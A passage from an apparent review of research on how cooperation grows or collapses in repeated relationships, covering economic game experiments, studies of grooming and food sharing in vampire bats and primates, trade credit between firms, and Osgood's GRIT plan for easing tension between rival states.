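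The students' plans also suggest how misjudging a partner can set off a downward spiral. With substitutes, the best reply to full cooperation is less cooperative than the one-round equilibrium, and 22% to 37% of plans called for the same harsh action in return. With complements, the best reply to full cooperation is still partly cooperative, and only 2% to 4% of plans called for the harshest action in return. An equally selfish partner therefore provoked much less retaliation with complements.

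### A steeper best response

If complements help cooperation because selfish players follow cooperative ones, a steeper best response should help more. *Optimization Incentives in Dilemma Games with Strategic Complementarity* (Potters and Suetens, 2020) provides some evidence for this, although the researchers' main question was whether stronger incentives to best-respond reduce cooperation. They ran four games with complements at the University of Copenhagen. Fixed pairs played for 30 rounds, choosing numbers from 0 to 10. In every game, the one-round equilibrium choice was 2 and the best joint choice was 8, and the payoff when both players made either choice was the same across games.

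| | Game A | Game B | Game C | Game D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the best response | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss from missing the best response by one unit | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Payoff from best-responding to 8 | 140.4 | 209.5 | 140.4 | 123.1 |
| Payoff to a betrayed cooperator | 59.0 | −37.7 | 60.1 | 98.1 |
| Average choice | 3.7 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Full mutual cooperation | 7% | 3% | 25% | 15% |

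Average choices were much higher in the games with a slope of 0.6. The payoffs from betraying and being betrayed are almost identical in games A and C, so they can't explain the higher choices in game C. The loss from missing the best response is four times as large in game C, but that should push selfish players towards the one-round equilibrium. This loss is the same in games A and D, although betrayal is also less tempting and less harmful in game D. No single comparison changes only the slope, but together the comparisons suggest that the slope is the most likely cause.

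The results for full mutual cooperation are less certain. The difference between games A and C fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference between A and D fell well short. These comparisons involved only about 10 to 14 pairs per game.

Game B carries a much larger risk than game A because a betrayed cooperator loses heavily, yet the average choice was not significantly lower. Players did choose exactly the one-round equilibrium more often, 36% of the time compared with 14% in game A. The averages suggest that risk affects cooperation only weakly in a long game with a known end, as the calculation for 30 rounds would imply. Game B also raises the temptation to defect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of larger losses from betrayal.

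Students in game C already chose 6.6 on average in the first round, compared with 4.6 in game A, so best-responding to a partner's past moves cannot fully explain their choices. Potters and Suetens consider a model in which players reason a limited number of steps ahead. If Ann expects Ben to choose at random, her best reply to his average choice of 5 is 3.8 in game C and 2.6 in game A. The model correctly predicts higher choices in game C, but both predictions are well below what the students chose. Some students probably expected an early cooperative move to influence later rounds.

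### How far the results can be reconciled

The experimental results agree most closely on how players respond. In both Tilburg experiments, people followed a partner's changes more closely with complements, and reciprocal players made responses positive even with substitutes. The results differ on how often people try full cooperation.

Mermer and colleagues propose that substitutes do better when the risk of cooperating alone matters most, as in short games with an unknown end or games where players commit to a plan. They expect complements to do better in long games with a known end, or when players can easily change course. A preliminary meta-analysis by one of them is consistent with this proposal, finding that complements do relatively better when the end is known.

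The results with revisable plans fit this proposal only partly. Those games had an unknown end and lasted eight rounds on average, yet complements did at least as well as substitutes, possibly because the difference in risk was smaller. Mermer and colleagues calculate adapted thresholds of 0.77 and 0.58 for those games, which are closer together than the thresholds for their own. The outcome would then depend on the balance between the extra risk of starting with complements and the stronger following afterwards. This interpretation is reasonable, but it was made after the results were known, and no experiment has varied the risk and the following separately in otherwise identical games.

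The two Tilburg experiments differed in more than how the game ended. In the later one, relationships were shorter and each student went through at least 20 of them. First-round cooperation with substitutes grew over those repetitions, so experience could account for some of the change. The simulations by Mermer and colleagues can't be used to test this, because Mermer and colleagues assumed that cooperative players open with full cooperation three times as often with substitutes as with complements.

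### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

A useful next experiment would keep the two Tilburg games and vary the length of the relationship separately from whether players know when it will end. Some pairs could play exactly 10 or 30 rounds, and others could face an uncertain end with the same average length. Every student would play the same number of repeated games. If complements have an advantage because players build cooperation gradually, that advantage should appear in long relationships whether or not players know when they will end. If the advantage depends on a known end, it should also appear in the games of exactly 10 rounds.

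The experimenters could test the role of risk by insuring first-round cooperators in half of the groups. A player who opened at 25.5 and met a less cooperative partner would receive at least 27.71, the payoff from the one-round equilibrium. This would remove the immediate loss without changing the partner's temptation to cooperate less or the slope of the best response. If risk keeps people from opening cooperatively with complements, insurance should close most of the gap in first-round cooperation between complements and substitutes. If the gap remained, something else would have to explain it, perhaps what players expect to happen in later rounds.

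Having one player move first would help separate risk from the willingness to follow, because the second player already knows the first player's move. Ghidoni and Suetens use this design for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*. In the Tilburg games, a second player who sees a choice of 25.5 can earn 60.14 by best-responding or 41.94 by matching it, whether choices are complements or substitutes. If fear of betrayal causes the difference in full cooperation, first movers should open at 25.5 less often with complements, but second movers should match it equally often in both games.

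## Experiments on escalation, mistakes and breakdown

When people can choose how much to give, they usually give more over time. Gilbert Roberts, who had helped propose raise-the-stakes, and his colleague Renwick tested the strategy on people in *The development of cooperative relationships*. In each round, players decided how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled it. Donations rose over the rounds, whether the partner was a stooge who returned the same amount or another player who could give any amount. Players also closely followed the rises and falls in their partners' donations. But they opened with more than the minimal offer that raise-the-stakes prescribes.

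### Partners who match and partners who undercut

A player who opens generously can be exploited by someone who always gives slightly less. Van den Bergh and Dewitte, in *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*, paired 57 students with computer programs that the students believed were other people. In each round a student had ten coins to keep or give, and the experimenters doubled every coin given. Both programs opened by giving six coins. After that, one matched the student's last gift and the other gave one coin less than that gift. Students played ten rounds at a time without knowing how many there would be.

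| | Matching program | Undercutting program |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between round number and student's gift (transformed) | 0.57 | −0.71 |
| Student's earnings in coins | 162.6 | 131.9 |
| Program's earnings in coins | 165.1 | 131.1 |

Gifts rose steadily in games against the matching program and fell steadily in games against the undercutting one. Two players would have earned 100 coins each by keeping everything and 200 each by giving everything. Students earned about 63% of that possible gain with the matching program and 32% with the undercutting one.

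Van den Bergh and Dewitte conclude that people's version of raise-the-stakes is robust, because the undercutting program earned no more than the students did. But the students gave up a lot of potential earnings to stay level with it. A student who gave all ten coins in every round would have received nine back in each round from round 2 onwards, doubled to 18, and earned 174 in total. The program's response slope is still 1, so giving more still raised a student's earnings. The program would have earned 213, though, and students who didn't know its rule couldn't be sure that it would keep giving.

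Each student also played both programs after a warning that the computers might transmit some choices wrongly. The average correlation between round and gift was −0.17 after the warning and 0.03 without it, and the effect was similar for both programs. No errors occurred, so this is evidence of caution about possible mistakes, but it doesn't show how people respond to actual ones. In the games with the warning, a message also interrupted play after round 6, which may account for some of the difference.

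### Stakes that players choose themselves

In the two-round game with unequal stakes, Andreoni and colleagues let the players decide how to divide ten tokens between the rounds. Each player proposed a division, and the computer picked one of the two proposals, but the players did not learn whose it was. Players had a new partner in each of 20 games. The comparison was an earlier experiment in which the computer drew the division at random.

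At first, most players started large, putting more at stake in round 1 than later. Between the first six games and the last six, the average share who started large fell from 61% to 36%, while the share who started small rose from 36% to 54%. In a separate session of 40 games, the share who started small rose from 45% to 64%. Players were moving toward a more profitable division of the tokens, since even when they chose it themselves, joint earnings peaked with about a third of the tokens in round 1.

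The gain from starting small was modest, however. A pair earned 20 tokens if both players always defected and 60 if both always cooperated, and the average with random divisions was about 28. According to the curves that Andreoni and colleagues fitted to their results, the best division earned a pair only 0.7 to 1.1 tokens more than equal stakes, depending on the condition and the players' experience. Starting too small made a larger difference, as leaving 90% of the tokens for round 2 earned a pair about 3.7 tokens less than the best division when divisions were random.

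Whether the players had chosen the stakes themselves mattered more. In the last ten games, pairs with a fairly balanced division (40% to 60% of the tokens in round 2) earned 4.4 tokens more, or about 19%, when one of the players had chosen it than when the computer had. The difference was not significant for lopsided divisions.

Players may have learned something about their partner from the proposals. Suppose Ann proposes 60% for round 2 and the computer announces 50%. She knows that Ben proposed 50% and that they want similar games. If the computer announces 60%, she can't tell whether Ben agreed or the computer picked her proposal. In the last ten games, players who could tell that their partner had made a similar proposal were 22 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round 1 than players who couldn't tell what their partner had proposed, although the difference was only marginally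 significant. Over all 20 games there was no difference. Perhaps players needed experience before they could interpret a proposal. People who propose balanced stakes may also be more cooperative to begin with, which would raise earnings even if nobody inferred anything from the proposals.

### When gradual trust helped and when it hurt

Kartal and colleagues tested their theory of gradual trust with 684 students. In each version of the game, some senders could choose any of three levels of trust, while others could choose only the highest. One receiver in eight was a computer that always honoured trust, and each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. The table gives joint earnings as a share of the possible gain from full cooperation.

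| Version | Three levels of trust | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33% | 46% |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 27% | 31% |
| Honoured trust earns the sender less | 38% | 38% |
| As above, and three receivers in eight always betray | 13% | 1% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. When many receivers were certain to betray and the gains from trust were small, few senders took the all-or-nothing risk, and small steps allowed some cooperation that would otherwise have been lost. In the baseline version, most senders were willing to take that risk, so small steps mainly delayed high trust, and receivers lost the most from the delay.

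Starting small still made sense for senders who had the option. Between 54% and 69% of senders opened with low trust, and those who built up trust as the theory predicts earned more than those who used other strategies. But senders as a group gained from having three levels of trust only in the last of the four versions, although in theory they should have gained in all of them. Kartal and colleagues suggest that the gains were missing elsewhere because receivers were more trustworthy when trust was all or nothing.

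So starting small raised earnings where betrayal was likely enough to keep people from trusting at all. Elsewhere it mostly reflected caution, which was reasonable for the individual sender but did little or nothing for the pair.

### What a small test reveals

A small test of trust is less informative if people who would betray a large trust still honour a small one. In the first round of the baseline version, human receivers honoured low trust 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%. The theory predicts some of this difference, because an untrustworthy receiver can profit by honouring low trust and waiting for a larger trust to betray.

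People also behave this way when they have no reputation to build. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* compares people's choices in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with different stakes. In a game with a single stake, 40 people cooperated fully and 151 did not cooperate at all. The table shows how often the same people cooperated in other games.

| | Low stake | Medium stake | High stake |
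|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperators | 90% | 90% | 82.5% |
| Non-cooperators | 71.5% | 49% | 24.5% |

Suppose Ann draws a partner at random from these two groups and has a 21% chance of getting a full cooperator. If the partner cooperates at the low stake, that chance rises only to 25%, compared with 47% if the partner cooperates at the high stake. A low-stake test protects her from a large loss, but passing it is weak evidence that the partner will cooperate when more is at stake.

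### Investing before the first round

Partners can also invest beforehand to make later cooperation more valuable. Casoria and Ciccone (2019), in *Do upfront investments increase cooperation?*, studied this with 432 students at Maastricht University. Before each repeated prisoner's dilemma, some students chose how many of eight units to invest, and partners saw each other's choices. Each unit added 2 to the investor's payoff from cooperating in each round. Mutual cooperation earned a player 32 with no investment and 48 with full investment. Mutual defection earned 25, and defecting against a cooperator earned 50. Full investment by both partners thus lowered the critical discount factor from 0.72 to 0.08.

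Short games had a 35% chance of another round and long games a 75% chance. About 40% of investments were zero, and just over 20% were the full eight units. The next table shows how often students cooperated, depending on what they and their partner had invested.

| Own investment | Partner's investment | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0–4 | 6% | 9% |
| 0–4 | 5–8 | 12% | 14% |
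| 5–8 | 0–4 | 25% | 27% |
| 5–8 | 5–8 | 63% | 62% |

Students cooperated far more when both partners had invested heavily, even in short games. When both had invested little, they cooperated no more than students who had no chance to invest. Many students who had invested heavily met partners who had not, and then invested little or nothing in later games.

Casoria and Ciccone imposed the same pairs of investments on other students to separate the effect of the payoffs from the effect of choosing the investments. When both investments were low, students cooperated significantly less if they had chosen the amounts than if the experimenters had. When both were high, who had chosen the amounts made no significant difference. Students seem to have taken a low investment as a bad sign about their partner, but not a high one as an equally good sign. That would make sense if they knew that some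 people invest heavily to betray a trusting partner. Even between two high investors, more than a third of choices were defections.

Another possibility is that uncooperative students invested less. Casoria and Ciccone argue against this because high investors cooperated much more when their partner had also invested heavily, so their behaviour was not fixed. But low investors hardly responded to a high investment by their partner, so their low cooperation may reflect their own disposition as much as what they inferred from the investments. Students who took a low investment as a sign that their partner would not cooperate were therefore usually right, and the experiment is not good evidence that people harm themselves by mistaking a partner's caution for unwillingness to cooperate.

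### A larger investment when protection is weak

Weak legal protection can make a small investment pointless and a larger one worthwhile. *Investing to cooperate* (Benoit, Galbiati and Henry, 2017) reports an experiment in which an investor put in 0, 1, 6 or 11 tokens at the start. A larger investment gave a higher chance of a prize in each later round, and each round had an 85% chance of being followed by another. With legal protection, the investor kept each prize. Without it, the investor and a second player could share the prize equally, or either could try to take it all. If both tried, neither got anything.

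Taking the whole prize gains a player half a prize today but puts all future shares at risk. If p is the chance of a prize in each round, sharing can last when

0.85p/(1 − 0.85) ≥ 1, or p ≥ 0.176.

The size of the prize cancels out, so an investment has to provide at least a 17.6% chance of a prize per round.

Benoit and colleagues compared two versions of a game with the same expected return. The prize in the volatile version was twice as large as in the steady version but half as likely. With legal protection, investing one token was the best choice in both versions. Without it, one token was still enough to support sharing in the steady version, but prizes in the volatile version were too rare for one token to support sharing, so an investor had to put in more or give up on cooperation.

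Investors responded roughly as the theory predicts. Without protection, investments of one token were significantly less common in the volatile version, while investments of zero and of larger amounts were more common. When someone invested only one token in that version, the players, especially the second, were more likely to try to take the prize. Average investment was slightly higher without protection than with it, but investors were not necessarily better off, because they were investing more to secure cooperation that the law would otherwise have secured.

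### Fast responses and the last round

Cooperation often collapses near a known end, as it did in the 30-round games with strategic complements and substitutes. A player gains less from a late betrayal when the partner can respond faster.

*A Continuous Dilemma* reports experiments with 60-second prisoner's dilemmas in which players could change their action at any moment and payoffs accumulated continuously. In most of these games, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When the experimenters divided the game into eight subperiods, players cooperated less than half as much, and in one-shot games cooperation was close to zero. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the subperiods became shorter, and with one-second subperiods it approached the level in continuous time.

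Shorter subperiods reduce the gain from defecting just before the end. Suppose cooperating for the whole minute lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Defecting in the last subperiod then gains a player 0.125 if there are eight subperiods, but only about 0.017 if there are 60. Backward induction still predicts no cooperation in either case, but a player with 60 subperiods has very little to gain by being the first to stop and a lot to lose by stopping early. Shorter subperiods also mean more of them, so this comparison can't separate the effect of faster responses from the effect of more opportunities to respond.

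Knowing when the game will end also discourages players from building trust gradually, because each successful round leaves fewer rounds in which to use that trust. Kartal and colleagues cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2004) in which employers and workers knew how many rounds they would play. Successful relationships in that experiment had high wages and high effort from the beginning.

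### When moves go wrong

The strongest evidence on mistakes comes from Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. They had 384 people play repeated donation games in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. For most of these people, the computer reversed one move in eight at random, and told players when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's. At this error rate, two people who always intend to cooperate have a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without a reversal.

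The experimenters call players lenient if they keep cooperating after a partner's first defection, and forgiving if they cooperate again after they have begun to punish. The table covers each person's last four games.

| Benefit divided by cost | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Lenient responses | under 30% | 63% | 67% | 66% |
| Forgiving responses | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% |

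Cooperation is not an equilibrium at a ratio of 1.5, but it is at the other three. Most of the increase in cooperation came between 1.5 and 2. Under the stricter threshold, which requires tit-for-tat to be risk dominant, the jump would have come between 2 and 2.5. That threshold therefore predicted behaviour less well here than in games without errors.

A simple calculation suggests why so many people don't punish a first defection. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that Ben means to cooperate in every round, and thinks that otherwise he means to defect in every round. After one defection, there is still a 56% chance that he meant to cooperate and defected by mistake. After two in a row, the chance that both were mistakes is about 16%. Many players reported reasoning roughly this way, and the most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing.

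Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium. They had expected people to find it odd to cooperate right after both players defected, as the strategy requires. Tit-for-tat was also uncommon when cooperation was an equilibrium, perhaps because it performs so badly when there are errors.

Someone who defects every other round can easily exploit a lenient player who punishes only after two defections in a row. But cooperative strategies still earned more than uncooperative ones in the three versions where cooperation was an equilibrium. Between 14% and 23% of players in these versions still seem to have defected throughout, which Fudenberg and colleagues interpret as a sign that people had not finished learning what worked.

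Other players at the ratio of 4 faced fewer errors or none.

| Chance that a move goes wrong | None | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Lenient responses | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Forgiving responses | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People were more lenient when a defection might have been an accident. An error rate of 1 in 16 did not reduce cooperation, but a rate of 1 in 8 did. The calculation above implies less leniency at 1 in 16 than at 1 in 8, because a defection is less likely to be an error at the lower rate. Leniency was actually slightly higher at 1 in 16, which surprised the experimenters.

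These results do not necessarily contradict those of Van den Bergh and Dewitte, whose students became more cautious after a warning about errors. The two experiments measured different behaviours, and a person can be slow to raise a gift when messages are unreliable and also slow to punish a partner's first bad move. The students also did not know how often errors would happen, while the players in the donation games knew the exact rate.

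FORRT's replication atlas lists one repeat, by Camerer and colleagues (2016), of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. It was successful, with a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

### What the partner meant

If errors reduce cooperation because players can't tell what their partner intended, revealing those intentions should restore it. Rand and Fudenberg tested this in repeated games where the computer changed some moves but players could see the intended ones. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors. Most players responded only to intentions and used simpler strategies based on fewer past rounds. When cooperation was very valuable, some also forgave an attempted defection if an error had changed it to cooperation.

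Apparent motives can matter even when outcomes are identical. In dictator games, one person alone decides how to divide a sum. Boaz Keysar and colleagues found in 2008 that people repaid giving in like measure but responded more selfishly to taking, even when both acts left them with the same amount. Taking also tended to escalate.

This kind of difference could make downward spirals stronger than upward ones. Suppose Ann and Ben both respond to increases with a slope of 0.8 and to cuts with a slope of 1.2. Each time both have responded, an increase shrinks to 64% of its previous size, while a cut grows by 44%. But dictator games differ from mutual investment, and people may not see a partner who gives less than before as someone who takes.

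### Returning to cooperation

People are much worse at forgiveness, which restores cooperation after it breaks down, than at leniency, which keeps it from breaking down. Even in the most favourable version with one error in eight, players who had stopped cooperating resumed in only about a third of the rounds where they could have. At that rate, a player takes three rounds on average to resume, in a relationship that lasts about eight. With the lowest benefit, the rate was 15%, so resuming takes almost seven rounds.

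*Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation* (Horita, 2020) gives a reason why breakdowns last. Forty students played a 42-round game in fixed pairs. In each round, each student could keep 20 yen or give it to their partner, who then received 40. The screen showed the partner's last choice, but a quarter of the time it showed the opposite. Students knew that errors could happen but not how often.

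Both players' last moves together predicted students' choices better than the partner's last move alone. Students were more likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation and less likely to do so after mutual defection. This is close to the Semi-Grim pattern and unlike win-stay, lose-shift. A pair that has reached mutual defection therefore tends to stay there until one player cooperates even though the other has not recently done so.

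## Observations of animals, firms and states

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who meets whom and what each player learns about the other. Outside the laboratory, animals, firms and states mostly choose their own partners, keep the ones that suit them, and live through the same droughts, recessions and wars. As a result, help can rise, or appear to rise, on both sides of a relationship without either side responding to the other.

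### Vampire bats that meet as strangers

Vampire bats starve within a few days if they don't feed, and a hungry bat may receive regurgitated blood from another bat in its roost. Bats also groom one another, which is a much smaller sacrifice. *Reciprocity*, a review of animal studies, reports a correlation between the help that bats give and the help they receive, both in the wild and in captivity. That correlation comes from established relationships, so it provides little evidence of how those relationships began.

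In an experiment reported in 2020, Gerald Carter and colleagues caught adult female bats at two distant sites in Panama, put one bat with one to three strangers in a small cage, and later let all the bats mix in a larger cage for more than ten months. To prompt help, they kept one bat at a time alone and unfed for 24 hours, returned it for an hour, and recorded which bats groomed it or gave it blood. Strangers groomed each other more and more before they began to share food. Carter and colleagues interpreted this as consistent with raise-the-stakes, with partners moving from help that takes little from the giver to help that takes more.

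Seeing grooming before food sharing is weak evidence by itself, because observers had more chances to see grooming. Carter, Ripperger and colleagues (2024) reused some of these records in *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats*. On average, a pair had about 26 hours when observers could have seen grooming, but only 13 for food sharing, which counted only when the receiver was unfed. A bat that preferred a particular partner might also groom it first and feed it later, whatever the partner gave in return.

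Carter and colleagues scored video of 35 pairs of bats in their first six hours together to see whether friendlier first meetings led to stronger bonds, as they should if bats choose partners at first contact. Bats sniffed or licked each other in 30 pairs and were aggressive in three. Among the 26 pairs they could follow, neither kind of contact clearly predicted grooming or food sharing over the next ten months, although friendly contact tended to go with more grooming later. In a second group, time in contact during the first day did not strongly predict grooming over the next four months. These results count against instant preference, but they are compatible with explanations in which bonds develop over time, including reciprocity and familiarity.

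*Forced proximity promotes the formation of enduring cooperative relationships in vampire bats* tested the effect of familiarity more directly. The experimenters let bats that were strangers associate freely for six weeks, then confined randomly chosen groups of three in small cages for one week. Over the next nine weeks, when the bats could again choose their partners, grooming increased more in pairs that had shared a small cage than in other pairs. Because the groups were chosen at random, earlier preferences can't explain the difference.

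Time together can therefore strengthen a bond. But the confined bats could also groom each other during that week, so some of the effect may have come from exchanging help. Bonds also influence how much time bats spend together. *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* (Ripperger and Carter, 2021) used proximity sensors to track bats and found that closely bonded females often met again while foraging away from the roost.

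The bats' behaviour fits both raised stakes and growing familiarity. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving every pair the same time together and varying how much one bat helps the other. Only reciprocity predicts that the second bat will then give more to a more helpful partner.

### Impala and other animals that groom in turns

In 1992, Benjamin and Lynette Hart described more exact matching among impala. Two impala take turns grooming each other's head and neck in short bouts, and by the end each has given about as much as it received. Within one encounter, the response slope is close to 1.

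Impala match each other's short grooming bouts without building up to longer ones. Richard Connor argued in 1995 that dividing grooming into small parcels protects each animal, because a partner that walks away has gained only one unreturned bout. Dividing the 60-second prisoner's dilemmas into one-second subperiods had a similar effect.

A preference for familiar partners could explain which impala groom each other, but not why they alternate. Parasites could explain why partners give each other similar total amounts of grooming, since impala in the same place are likely to carry many ticks at the same time and both need grooming. *Programmed Grooming after 30 Years of Study* reports that hoofed species with greater exposure to parasites groom one another more and concentrate on places an animal can't reach itself. This helps explain why impala groom each other at all, but it doesn't explain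 the turn-taking either.

Even clear turn-taking may not last beyond the encounter. A cooperation spiral over days or weeks requires an animal to carry its response over to the next meeting, and the evidence from primates is mixed:

- **Chimpanzees:** As its title states, *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay*.
- **Mandrills:** In *The dynamics of grooming interactions*, the correlation between the grooming effort females gave and received in one period was 0.39. It fell to 0.23, too small to distinguish from zero, when the researchers left out grooming that the partner had returned at once. In an earlier period it stayed at about 0.9 without those bouts. Each analysis covered only six females.
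- **Baboons:** Louise Barrett and colleagues gave their answer in the title of a paper from 2000, *Female baboons do not raise the stakes but they give as good as they get*.

How much grooming an animal returns may also depend on what other partners are available. In *Market Powers Predict Reciprocal Grooming in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys*, monkeys returned about 30% of grooming bouts immediately, and they tended to groom for longer when they had been groomed for longer. The paper suggests that a local market sets the value of grooming. A monkey with few other potential partners may give more to keep its current one, even if that partner gives no more than before.

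Experiments can avoid some of these problems by controlling what an animal receives. *Experimental evidence for reciprocity in allogrooming among wild-type Norway rats* takes this approach and supports reciprocity in rats. The observations of impala did not involve a comparable manipulation.

### Why older business relationships look better

Suppliers raise the stakes with a customer when they deliver more goods before receiving payment. McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, surveyed 259 non-state manufacturers in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City between 1995 and 1997. In the survey, 91% of managers said a court could not enforce a contract with a customer. McMillan and Woodruff measured trust as the share of a bill that a customer could pay after delivery, which averaged 38% across 224 relationships.

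Customers who had bought from a supplier for two years received 14 percentage points more credit than new ones. Credit was 13 points lower where the supplier's main competitor was nearby, which fits Ghosh and Ray's argument that cheating is more tempting when a cheat can easily find another partner. Suppliers who had first heard about a customer from other manufacturers or business associations gave that customer 20 points more credit.

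The 14-point difference is between different relationships at one moment, so it doesn't show that credit grew in any of them. Suppose suppliers start with 100 customers on 20% credit and 100 on 60%, and never change a customer's terms. Half of the low-credit relationships end each year, but only a tenth of the high-credit ones do.

| Age of relationship | Remaining with 20% credit | Remaining with 60% credit | Average credit |
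|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 100 | 40% |
| One year | 50 | 90 | 46% |
| Two years | 25 | 81 | 51% |

Average credit rises by 11 points because the less trusting relationships disappear. McMillan and Woodruff analysed only ongoing relationships, and they note that the longest-running ones were almost certainly more successful than average. They also warn that high initial trust may make a relationship last longer, which would exaggerate the effect of time.

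### Following the same customers

Researchers can control for initial differences between customers by following each one over time. *Poultry in Motion* (Antràs and Foley, 2015) uses records of every transaction by one American exporter of frozen and refrigerated food, mostly poultry, covering about $7 billion of sales to more than 140 countries between 1996 and 2009.

Customers who had bought less than $25,000 in total paid in advance for 59.4% of their purchases by value, compared with 10.7% for those who had bought more than $5 million. Past sales had a much smaller effect when Antràs and Foley compared each customer only with itself. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of past sales lowered the chance of payment in advance by 3.7 percentage points. Extending that estimate from $25,000 to $5 million gives a fall of about 12 points, compared with 49 in the raw figures. The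 two measures aren't identical, but the gap suggests that most of the raw difference came from which customers became large buyers and where they were.

The remaining effect appeared only in countries without a common-law legal system. Exporters selling there had more reason to doubt that a court would enforce payment, so a customer's record may have mattered more. In common-law countries, the exporter sold only 4% of its goods on advance payment, which left little room for terms to improve.

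Colombian importers often switch from paying a foreign supplier in advance to buying on credit, but they rarely switch back. Most of these switches happen early in the relationship.

Comparing each relationship with itself over time doesn't remove every kind of selection. Suppose that over a year half of all relationships gain 10 points of credit and half lose 10, and that every relationship that lost credit then ends. The average change is zero, but a study that follows only the surviving relationships would show growth of 10 points.

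To avoid this, researchers can record every relationship from its first transaction until it ends. They can also look for an event that disrupts some relationships regardless of how well the partners were getting on.

### Kenyan roses before and during a crisis

*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) uses customs records of Kenyan rose exports from August 2004 to August 2008. Kenyan growers can sell at auction in the Netherlands or directly to foreign buyers. Direct sales depend on trust, because roses spoil so quickly that a court couldn't establish whether they had arrived in good condition.

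The auctions let researchers estimate what a direct relationship is worth. In any week, the buyer could keep the roses without paying, gaining the agreed price, and the grower could send them to auction instead, gaining the auction price minus the agreed price. Together these gains equal the auction value of the roses. If neither partner cheats in the most tempting week of the season, often the week of Valentine's Day, the future of the relationship must be worth at least that week's auction value to the two of them combined. *The value of international business relationships*, published by Microeconomic Insights, describes this as measuring a relationship by the largest temptation it can resist. The estimates averaged 3.8 weeks of revenue across relationships.

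This is the repeated-game condition that limits how much two partners can invest. It also implies that if the limit binds, a 10% rise in the auction price should reduce direct deliveries by about 10%, leaving the total temptation unchanged. The estimated reduction was 9.4%, with a wide margin of error.

Macchiavello and Morjaria also compared different relationships in one season and found that those with twice as many past shipments were worth 76% more. When they followed relationships that were active in all three seasons before the crisis, the figure was 53%. Selection therefore seems to explain some of the pattern but not all of it. The lower figure still covers only relationships that survived, and those that ended had been worth less.

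In January 2008, violence after a disputed election kept workers away from farms in some regions. Affected firms lost half their workers on average, compared with 1% elsewhere. None of the 74 firms surveyed had expected it. Growers who couldn't supply all their buyers had to decide which to put first.

During the violence, growers delivered most reliably to buyers they had known for a moderate time, and less reliably to newer and older ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by what buyers would infer from a failed delivery. In a new relationship, the grower has little to lose. In a relationship of moderate age, the grower has more to lose, and the buyer is still unsure about the grower. A long-standing buyer already trusts the grower and is likely to blame the violence for a failed delivery.

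Growers did not protect their oldest relationships most, as they should have if those were simply the better ones that had survived. The pattern is better evidence that buyers learn about growers over time. Although the violence was unrelated to how well each relationship was going, the ages of the relationships were not random. Buyers in older relationships may have differed in other ways, such as how easily they could find roses elsewhere.

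Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021) found in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry* that larger firms and those with direct buyers lost less production and fewer workers. Firms with direct buyers had more reason to keep delivering, but they may also have been better managed to begin with.

The poultry and rose studies both give evidence of growth within relationships. In both, though, one side may be learning whether the other is reliable, much as a small first stake reveals a bad partner. Trade then grows to the level the relationship can support. This growth doesn't require a cooperation spiral, in which the customer's response to better terms prompts the supplier to improve them again.

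### Osgood's proposal for rival states

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed in 1962 that a state could start such a spiral deliberately. He called the plan Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One government announces that it wants to reduce tension, then makes a series of small concessions on a published schedule. Each concession is easy to verify and leaves the country able to defend itself. The government invites its rival to respond but doesn't wait for a reply before taking the next step. If the rival reciprocates, the concessions become larger. If the rival exploits them, the government responds firmly, but only enough to undo the rival's gain.

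Unlike a raise-the-stakes player, Osgood's government keeps making concessions for a while even if its rival gives less, because a suspicious rival may take the first concession for a trick. In the linear model of responses, keeping to the schedule of concessions works like raising the fixed amount, so its effect can last, while the effect of a single concession would fade.

Svenn Lindskold and colleagues tested parts of the plan in laboratory games during the 1970s and 1980s. Students cooperated more with a programmed opponent that announced conciliatory moves and then carried them out. These results suggest that announcements help people interpret a concession, but the students weren't risking a country's security.

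In the best-known historical case, President Kennedy announced on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and both sides took further conciliatory steps. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni described the episode as a test of ideas like Osgood's.

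The timing fits, but both governments had just been through the Cuban missile crisis, and each had its own reasons to want a treaty. Similarly, in 1991 George H. W. Bush announced large unilateral cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with Soviet cuts within days. But after the failed coup in Moscow that August, both had reason to worry about who controlled the Soviet weapons.

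Other initiatives failed. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. A list of successful initiatives leaves out such failures, just as a sample of surviving customers leaves out those who left, so a fair test would have to count every serious attempt.

### Estimating how states respond to each other

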